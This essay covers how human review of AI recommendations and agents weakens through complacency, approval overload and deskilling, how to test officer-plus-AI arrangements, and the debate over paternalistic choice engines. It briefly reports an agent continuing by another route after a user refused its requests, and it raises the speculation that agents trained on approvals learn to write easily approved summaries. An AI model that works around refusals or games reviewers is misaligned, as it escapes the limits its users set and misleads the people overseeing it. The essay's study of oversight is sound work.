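In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as an automated system does more of the work, operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. An officer who once decided forty files a day may now have to decide only the one the model can't handle, which is likely to be the hardest.

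Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this by giving recruiters AI of differing quality to help them assess job applicants. Those with better AI reviewed the applicants less carefully, which he compared to falling asleep at the wheel. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had the higher-quality AI. The better AI may still be the right choice for an employer, because a careless reviewer with an excellent model may let fewer errors through than a careful reviewer with a poor one.

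Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. A new version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds one, catches 40 per cent, so 6 get through. The reviewer has become half as good at catching errors, but the agency still makes 70 per cent fewer of them.

The designer needs to know both that wrong decisions have fallen from 20 to six and that the reviewer's catch rate has halved. A manager who sees only the first figure may not realise that the review has become much less effective, and one who sees only the second may go back to the old model. The designer also needs both figures to predict what would happen if the model got worse. If a change in the income rules pushed its errors back up to 100 and the reviewer still caught 40 per cent, 60 would pass, three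 times as many as with the old model.

Each correction also takes more of the reviewers' time. At five minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 files takes about 83 hours. That time produced 80 corrections with the old model, or about one hour each, but produces only four with the new model, or about 21 hours each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

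The reduction in errors can disappear if the volume grows. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, six errors pass with the new model. If the agency used it for 5,000 recommendations, 30 errors would pass, compared with 20 before.

### More approvals than anyone can read

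Agents give reviewers more to approve because they work faster than people and may need several approvals for one task. An agent that handles a housing claim might ask permission to open a tax record, correct a date, change the payment and send a letter. If it asks ten times per claim, forty claims a day produce 400 requests.

| Approvals in a day with 420 minutes for review | Time for each |
|---|---|
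| 40 | 10.5 minutes |
| 120 | 3.5 minutes |
| 400 | 63 seconds |
| 2,000 | 13 seconds |

If a proper check takes six minutes, the officer can do 70 a day, however motivated she is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

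*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, in which 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In 68 per cent, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops limit the damage an agent can do, but they also create more interruptions for reviewers.

Some people respond by turning the approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that a weakness in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had chosen a setting that allowed everything. In 31, the request did not show the user what would happen. For example, a short command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The analysis covers only cases where something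 went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval does harm.

People who keep approving an agent's requests by hand may not be checking them either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing can be tiring too. One interviewee rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether its actions were still within the limit they had tried to set.

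Some of the few measurements of reviewers over time come from programmers who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

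Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Suppliers updated the agents during 2025, which may have improved the code, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. The study therefore shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they let more faults through.

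Mitchell and colleagues also argue, though they haven't shown, that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers could teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

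### Losing skill and learning the AI's errors

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens professionals' unaided skill comes from Poland. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

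The study was observational, and Margondai and colleagues set out the objections to it. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Only 19 doctors took part, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although both would probably have fallen if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of AI did not improve detection. Doctors could still have come to rely on an aid that did little for them. The fall in detection does not prove that they lost skill, but it is a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere.

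Research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. By analogy, a benefits officer would not forget how to change a payment record, but she might get worse at working out why two income records don't match. An officer who has used the model since her first day may never learn how to do this.

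Experiments on learning suggest that the kind of help AI gives matters. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than those who practised without AI, but worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Spatola's opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes a similar pattern in his own research, though it gives no figures. Aids that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and when they later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

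In another experiment, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Margondai and colleagues treat the experiment as suggestive at most. In the first session, 83 per cent of the language-model group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written, but this doesn't show that they were unable to write one themselves.

Older tools give some reason for optimism. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can also do the reasoning for them. Margondai and colleagues treat it as an open hypothesis that this difference makes generative AI more harmful.

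People may also learn the AI's mistakes. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, cite experiments in which users kept reproducing the biases in an AI's recommendations when they later judged alone. If a model often treats gifts from relatives as wages, officers could keep making that error after the agency has corrected or withdrawn the model. Having officers record their own answer before seeing the model's would then offer less protection, because the two answers would no longer be independent. Retraining the model on the officers' decisions could also reintroduce the error.

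### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Laboratory experiments found better detection of the kinds seeded | Officers may still miss other kinds |
| Feedback on missed errors | One field experiment found fewer misses | False alarms increase |
| Review by risk | A simulation supports combining it with ordinary review | Errors in files rated safe go unread |
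| Caps on workload | Arithmetic and reports of fatigue | Unreviewed work piles up or goes through |
| Rotation and breaks | Indirect, from vigilance research and code review | New reviewers do not know the model's usual errors |
| Regular unaided practice | Mainly professional custom in aviation | Officers may practise errors learned from the AI |

**Seeded errors** are wrong outputs that an agency inserts to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners at once when they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training.

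Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. They asked students to look for rare letters among similar shapes, and in some blocks they added extra targets followed by feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, participants found 75.6 per cent of real targets with the extra targets, up from 68.0 per cent without them, and false alarms did not increase significantly. This is encouraging because several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

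In another experiment, planting targets of only one type did not make students better at finding the other type. An agency that plants only wrong dates of birth should therefore not expect officers to notice more misapplied savings rules. Seeding may also add little where two people already read each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

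Seeding also lets the agency measure the catch rate. Ten real errors in 1,000 files are too few for this, and the agency doesn't know where they are. If officers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the agency can estimate their catch rate for errors of that kind at 40 per cent, give or take about 14 points. The software must remove every seeded error before it can affect a claimant. Managers should be careful about using the scores to discipline individuals, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may focus on whatever is measured.

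**Feedback on missed errors** can reduce misses, although Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect worse. The effect depends on how often the feedback teaches people to expect errors. Epping and colleagues had 290 online annotators look for cancerous blood cells in a mix of ordinary images, 20 per cent of which were cancerous, and images on which they received feedback. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20 per cent, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. A benefits office could likewise choose feedback cases that contain more errors than usual, as long as it monitors how many valid recommendations officers then reject.

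Epping and colleagues also asked some annotators for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used images with known answers to correct these estimates, first for each person and then for groups of nine. When the feedback reflected how rare cancerous cells really were, nine pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of them, while the corrected probabilities missed about 9 per cent, with false alarms at around 3 per cent. This method would cost too much for routine claims, but an agency might use it to label the files it uses to test or train a model.

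**Review by risk** sends officers the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Suppose the riskiest 200 of the 1,000 recommendations contain seven of the ten errors. Errors then make up 3.5 per cent of what the officer sees instead of 1 per cent, and she has five times as long for each file. If she catches five of the seven, she does better than when she read all 1,000 and caught four.

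She will never see the other three errors. A random sample of 100 of the remaining 800 files would probably contain none of them, so the agency has to keep sampling for months to learn how often such errors occur. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-aid programme, also supports reading some unflagged files. If the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 25 when ordinary review continued as well. Even if the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when ordinary review continued.

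**Workload caps** can be calculated from the minutes each case needs. Three officers with 420 minutes each per day can review 210 actions at six minutes per action. If agents produce 2,000 actions a day, managers have to slow the agents, hire more staff or decide openly which nine-tenths nobody will read. Without a cap, the officers make that choice themselves by skimming. The cap also has to replace any target that rewards officers for finishing more files.

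**Rotation and breaks** have less direct support. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation partly because approvals rose with a reviewer's experience of agents' code rather than with the calendar date, but they did not test whether rotation helps. Leaving officers to judge when they need a break is risky because they may not notice when the AI is misleading them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which misleading AI advice was linked to nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using the AI, yet all the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them.

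**Regular unaided practice** is already used in aviation, where pilots sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills, as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes. A benefits office could have its officers practise on closed files with known outcomes, so that their mistakes do not affect claimants. The same sessions can measure deskilling. Di Santi and Florida propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their score by the time between tests. If officers' accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent in six months, they are losing one percentage point a month. A fall of that size could easily be chance for one officer tested on 50 files each time, so the office should pool the results of many officers. It should also show officers which files they got wrong, because those who have learned the model's mistakes would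 otherwise keep practising them.

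## Testing the person and the AI together

Every screen and review arrangement described so far can cause errors as well as prevent them. Before an agency uses a model on live claims, it can run a trial on closed files to find out how many wrong decisions its officers will make with the model's help.

### The decision and the standard of truth

The trial should test the decision the officer makes, which is whether to suspend the payment today, rather than whether the claimant has undeclared income. An officer may suspect undeclared wages and still want to ask the claimant about them before suspending the payment.

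Every file also needs a right answer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of breast screening, used biopsy-confirmed cancers and normal mammograms from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. A benefits agency could use tribunal rulings and confirmed payroll records. For other files, two experienced officers could decide separately without seeing the model's output, and a third could settle disagreements. Files on which the first two disagree should stay in the trial, with their results reported separately, because leaving them out would make the test easier than the job.

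Better decisions do not always lead to better outcomes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check their notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. The tool improved clinicians' decisions but made no significant difference to patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This may be because many primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician decides. Similarly, a trial on closed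 files can show whether officers make fewer wrongful suspensions, but not whether fewer tenants fall behind on the rent.

### Person alone, AI alone and both

The trial has to compare officers working alone, the AI working alone and officers working with the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Without the model's own score, the researchers could have concluded that the model had little to offer, when in fact the physicians had made little use of its abilities.

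The trial should assign officers to the two human groups at random and give both groups the same files. The officers should be the people who will use the system, and they should work with their usual records and daily target. Time pressure can change how much the AI helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI, they did as well as colleagues who had no limit. A trial that gives officers all the time they want may therefore underestimate the benefit of a good model.

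The files should also be as untidy as real ones. Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, and in a written case somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Access to the original records can also help people catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some of the risk scores they saw were wrong because of a fault, but the workers could still look up the correct family history, and their overrides reduced the effect of the fault. A trial that showed officers only the AI's summary would remove that protection.

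### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy by type of error | Wrongful suspensions as a share of valid claims, and missed overpayments as a share of improper claims | Whether the AI reduces one harm by increasing another |
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of files with wrong advice on which the officer follows it | Over-reliance |
| Right advice rejected | Share of files with right advice on which the officer decides otherwise | Under-reliance |
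| Change from first to final answer | Answers that go from wrong to right, and from right to wrong | Whether the advice changed the result |
| Time spent | Minutes per file, including corrections | Whether the agency can afford the arrangement |

The two reliance measures need different denominators. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calculates the rate of accepting wrong advice only from the trials where the AI was wrong. If an officer decides 30 files and accepts three of the six wrong recommendations, her rate is 50%. Dividing by all 30 files would give 10%.

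Agreement with the AI is easier to count, but like the override rate, it doesn't show whether the officer was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer.

Comparing people's first and final answers separates errors the AI caused from errors they would have made anyway. Suppose officers receive wrong advice on 100 files and decide 40 of them wrongly. They had made the same mistake on 25 of those files before they saw the advice, and they abandoned a right answer on the other 15. Over-reliance is 40 per cent, but the AI misled them on only 15 of the 75 files they had first got right, or 20 per cent. Researchers call the share of right first answers that people keep despite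 wrong advice, here 80 per cent, relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice.

Asking people for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for one. If the finished system will show its advice as soon as an officer opens a file, the trial should do the same. The agency can then use the unaided group's errors on the same files as the baseline. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) made this comparison in an experiment on judging tutoring. People who saw wrong AI suggestions gave wrong answers significantly more often than people who saw no suggestions.

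### Why trust questionnaires do not replace these measures

Asking officers how much they trust the system is easier than testing them, but their answers don't measure whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has no choice.

In the early Kenyan study, all surveyed clinicians with AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and 75 per cent called the effect substantial. Errors had fallen, but Penda Health could not have learned from the survey whether they fell by 16 per cent or 60 per cent.

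In a review of 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' attitudes to AI usually predicted how often they accepted its recommendations, so a questionnaire can help to explain why officers ignore a tool. But accepting more recommendations helps only if they are right, and just two of the studies measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

### How many officers and how many wrong outputs

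Suppose officers accept 50 per cent of wrong advice on the present screen, and the agency hopes a new screen will reduce this to 30 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall (the power of the trial) and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of observations it needs in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

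The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, the 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, and the 0.4 is the average of the two acceptance rates. Each observation is one officer's response to one wrong output.

The formula applies to independent observations, but an officer who trusts the AI will tend to accept all the wrong advice she sees. If each officer sees six wrong outputs and the correlation between one officer's responses is 0.2, the agency has to multiply 93 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2, which is 2. Each group then needs 186 observations, or 31 officers. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which a small pilot can check.

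| Wrong outputs per officer | Officers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 6 | 31 |
| 12 | 25 |

Doubling the wrong outputs per officer from six to 12 reduces the number of officers needed by only six per group, and no number of outputs would bring it below 19. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, would take about 130 officers in each group, with each officer still seeing six wrong outputs. The median study in Jackson and colleagues' review, which excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, had 86 in total.

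If the model is wrong on 2 per cent of files, each group of officers would have to decide 9,300 files to see 186 wrong outputs. At ten minutes a file, this would take 1,550 hours, and experts would have to check all the files to find the wrong outputs. With seeded errors, each officer could decide 30 files, six of them with wrong advice, and the group would need only 155 hours.

The seeded errors should be ones the model has made on old files, in roughly the same proportions, because officers catch some kinds of error far more easily than others. Different officers should also see different errors, or the result may depend on six unusual files.

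### What seeding distorts

In the example, 20% of the advice is wrong instead of 2%. The mammography experiment described earlier used an even higher rate, with 12 of 40 suggestions (30%) wrong, and Sánchez warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

A high AI error rate can make human review look more useful than it is. Suppose the officers in the trial accept 30 per cent of wrong advice and reject 10 per cent of right advice. The table applies these rates to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

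| | Trial, with 200 wrong outputs | Normal use, with 20 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 60 | 6 |
| Right advice rejected | 80 | 98 |
| Wrong decisions by officers with AI | 140 | 104 |
| Wrong decisions by the AI alone | 200 | 20 |

The officers make fewer errors than the AI in the trial, but in normal use they would make five times as many as the AI, mostly by rejecting correct advice. An agency should therefore always recalculate the accuracy from a seeded trial for the natural error rate before quoting it.

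Recalculating does not correct for changes in behaviour. Officers who keep finding errors become suspicious and check more carefully, so they miss a smaller share of errors than they would if errors were rare. To measure how large this difference can be, Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12 per cent.

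A laboratory test alone would have underestimated the clinic's miss rate by more than half. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rare cancer is in ordinary screening, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. The gap may differ when people check AI advice.

An agency can estimate the effect by seeding errors at two rates. For example, half the officers could see six errors in 30 files and the other half six errors in 120. If officers accept 30 per cent of the wrong advice at the higher rate and 40 per cent at the lower rate, the agency should expect them to accept at least 40 per cent in normal use. It should tell everyone that the trial contains some wrong outputs, but not how many, and ask afterwards how many they suspected.

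Planted cases can also change how readily people object. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases shifted readers' threshold for reporting a tumour. The agency should therefore check whether officers who catch more planted errors also reject more correct advice.

### Crowdworkers, incentives and novelty

Professionals are expensive to recruit, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. *AI Knows Best?* tested both professional tutors and crowdworkers. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly on 66 per cent of questions and crowdworkers on 75.5 per cent. When it gave written reasons instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. No fixed correction can therefore convert crowdworkers' results into professionals'. Crowdworkers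 can help an agency find a confusing screen cheaply, but officers should take part in the trial used to decide whether to buy the system.

Crowdworkers also have little at stake except their pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on crowdworkers who made decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount, and only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. One experiment found that rewards affected over-reliance, but another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust within the narrow range it tested.

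Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to decide what behaviour they want before they set the pay. An agency that paid officers for each seeded error they caught would encourage them to reject everything. If a wrongful suspension does three times as much harm as a missed overpayment, it should reduce the bonus by three times as much. Salaried officers may not need a bonus, but the test should include the targets and audits they face in their normal work.

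People may also behave differently once a system is no longer new. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that the effects in their abstention experiment may change with experience, since participants used the AI for only about fifteen minutes. Only one of the 45 clinical studies followed changes over time. In the stethoscope trial, most practices had largely stopped using the device within a year. A trial should therefore run for several weeks and compare the last week with the first.

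### Results from other settings

It is risky to accept a supplier's successful trial from elsewhere in place of a local one, because the effects of AI varied across the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. Jackson and colleagues suggest that part of the variation depends on how good the clinicians already are compared with the AI, because strong clinicians have less to gain from accepting its advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work, and 12 used a simulated AI.

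Results can vary even among tests of the same kind of tool on real patients. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. But the share was 34.5 per cent with AI and 32.9 per cent without it in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, and 38.4 and 37.7 per cent in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*. Neither difference was statistically significant, though both trials were too small to rule out a gain of several points. They do not overturn the pooled result, but they do show that a clinic cannot count on the average gain.

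### Retesting after a change

A trial tests one version of the model with one screen and one set of instructions. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). It enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and the results appeared in the summer of 2026. By then, a buyer might well be offered a different model.

An update that makes the model more accurate can still lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the old model was wrong on 50 of 1,000 files. Officers had learned where it went wrong and caught 60 per cent of its errors, so 20 got through. The new model is wrong on only 40, but 30 of these errors are of kinds the officers have never seen. If they catch 60 per cent of the 10 familiar errors and 20 per cent of the 30 new ones, 28 get through.

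The contract should require the supplier to notify the agency of every change. The agency can then run the new version on the closed files from the trial, which takes no officers' time, and list the files where its answer differs from the old version's. If the new version makes no new errors, the earlier results probably still hold. If the kinds of error or the screen have changed, the agency should repeat the trial with officers.

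### Thresholds for proceeding, redesigning or stopping

The agency should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat any result as good enough. It can derive them from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Suppose the model wrongly recommends suspension on 20 of every 1,000 files, and the agency decides that at most five of those suspensions may go through. The threshold is then that officers accept no more than 25 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

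With the equivalent of 93 independent observations, the margin of error is wide enough that an observed rate of 25 per cent could reflect a true rate as high as 34 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 25 per cent, the agency would need to observe a rate of about 17 per cent or less.

| Result, after recalculating for the natural error rate | Decision |
|---|---|
| Officers with AI do clearly less harm than officers alone, wrong advice stays under the ceiling, and no group of claimants does worse | Proceed to limited live use |
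| Officers with AI do better than officers alone, but the AI alone does much better | Redesign the display or the division of work, because officers are rejecting good advice |
| Officers accept too much wrong advice, mostly of one kind | Redesign so that officers decide those files without advice |
| The margin of error includes both a useful gain and a serious loss | Extend the trial before deciding |
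| Officers with AI do as much harm as officers alone, or more, even after a redesign | Stop |
| The AI makes severe, irreversible errors that officers rarely catch | Stop, whatever the average accuracy |

For limited live use, the agency might run the tool in one office for three months and compare it with a similar office that works as before. It can include a few seeded errors in the ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. Their radiologists had agreed to this in advance, and the researchers gave the inserted cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. If officers accept clearly more than 25 per cent of the seeded errors, the agency should withdraw the tool and return to the redesign.

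## Helping people with personal choices

A benefits agency can test an AI because a tribunal ruling or a payroll record may eventually show which decisions were right. When someone chooses a pension, an insurance plan, a car or a medical treatment, there is often no such record. Two patients with the same illness may reasonably choose differently because one fears the operation and the other fears the wait. Software can still supply facts and do arithmetic, but its designer has to decide what counts as an error, and economists disagree about that.

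### The errors choosers make

Behavioural scientists attribute many poor choices to a few causes. A buyer may lack information, such as what a refrigerator costs to run, or may have it but consider only the price and size. Present bias may lead her to give too much weight to what she pays today compared with what she will pay later. If she is too optimistic about her health, she may choose insurance that covers very little. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) calls the costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities".

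The evidence on how often buyers neglect the future is mixed. In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers responded little when a fuel-economy figure was corrected. They treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. But other studies found that buyers choose different cars when petrol prices change, so they do consider fuel costs. Giving buyers more information about fuel economy did not change which cars they chose. They may already have taken fuel into account, or information alone may not overcome present bias.

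Measures aimed at everyone can also miss the people who need them. Sunstein describes research in which graphic warnings on sugary drinks had less effect on people with self-control problems than on others. The average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. A label can therefore reduce average consumption and still leave people worse off.

### Choice engines

Sunstein's remedy is the choice engine, a tool that asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends one or more options. At its mildest, it lists suitable pension plans. It could also mark one as best, enrol the person in it unless she opts out, or put extra clicks in front of a plan with high fees. The strictest version would forbid her to choose any plan except the recommended one. Sunstein generally wants to preserve freedom of choice, but he accepts that serious harm can justify overriding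 it.

In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a mid-size car with good fuel economy. It listed seven models with their fuel economy and main features, and he thought the answer was pretty good. But the list had no prices, and ChatGPT did not ask how far he drove, so he could not have used the answer to compare the cars' lifetime costs. Newer chatbots can look up prices and ask follow-up questions, but a designer still has to make sure they do.

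### Two refrigerators

Suppose two refrigerators differ only in price and electricity use, and each lasts ten years.

| | Refrigerator A | Refrigerator B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | £400 | £550 |
| Electricity per year | £75 | £37.50 |
| Total cost after 3 years | £625 | £662.50 |
| Total cost after 10 years | £1,150 | £925 |

Refrigerator B costs £150 more to buy but saves £225 overall. Money saved later is worth less than the same amount today, because today's money can earn interest. At 4 per cent a year, ten years of lower bills are worth about £304 today, roughly twice the extra purchase price. A buyer who valued future savings as little as the car buyers did would value those savings at £49 to £119 and choose A.

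A choice engine could correct this by showing the ten-year total beside the price. But A is the better choice for some buyers. Someone who will move out in three years and leave the refrigerator behind saves £37.50 with A. Someone who would have to borrow the extra £150 at 30 per cent would pay £45 in interest in the first year, more than she would save on electricity. A shop's sales records don't show whether a buyer had a reason like these or ignored the running costs, so the engine has to ask how long the buyer will keep the refrigerator and how she will pay.

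Even after asking, the engine's designer has to assume that the buyer ought to care about her future self. Sunstein acknowledges that someone might see herself in ten years as a different person who deserves less of her concern, but he assumes that a rational person adds up her well-being over her whole life, allowing for a reasonable discount rate.

### Better off by whose judgment?

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes three camps in the dispute over paternalism. Coercive paternalists think people's errors strengthen the case for bans and mandates. Libertarian paternalists, including Sunstein, prefer nudges, such as reminders and automatic enrolment, which steer people but leave them free to choose. Antipaternalists deny that behavioral research justifies either approach.

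Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler say that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) defends this standard with the example of Edna, a professor who wants to join her university's retirement plan but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university enrols her automatically. He compares such help to satellite navigation, which suggests a better route to the destination the driver has chosen.

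The economist Robert Sugden accepts the standard in cases like Edna's, but objects to it for people whose preferences depend on how someone presents the options. In one of Sunstein's own examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation. If his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it, he has the operation and thinks he chose well. If the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it, he declines and also thinks he chose well. The doctor therefore cannot use Thomas's own judgment to decide which losses to emphasise.

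One possible solution is to ask what Thomas would choose if he had all the facts and made no psychological errors. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that psychology gives no reason to believe in a stable preference underneath the errors. He also doubts that Thomas's satisfaction would last, because just before the operation Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had declined.

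Sunstein concedes that the standard does not give a single answer here. He would look directly at people's well-being, or at what informed people choose when they must choose actively. He adds that the standard still rules out nudges whose results the person dislikes. That is a reasonable minimum, but it would allow an adviser to steer Thomas either way. A decision aid could instead show him the benefits and risks in both forms and check whether his answer changes. If it does, the aid should tell him so and not present either answer as his real preference.

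Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden replies that it is very easy to say yes to a question about any issue, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers used a panic button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is at most about 6 per cent of users in a year, but the figure does not show how many of the others had a problem.

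Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), emphasise that an adviser would have to know how much a particular person neglects the future, what she already does to compensate, and whether another error offsets this neglect. Evidence that people neglect the future on average is not enough. For example, a man who gives too little weight to future medical bills but exaggerates his risk of illness may end up with about the right insurance. If software corrects only his estimate of the risk, he may buy too little.

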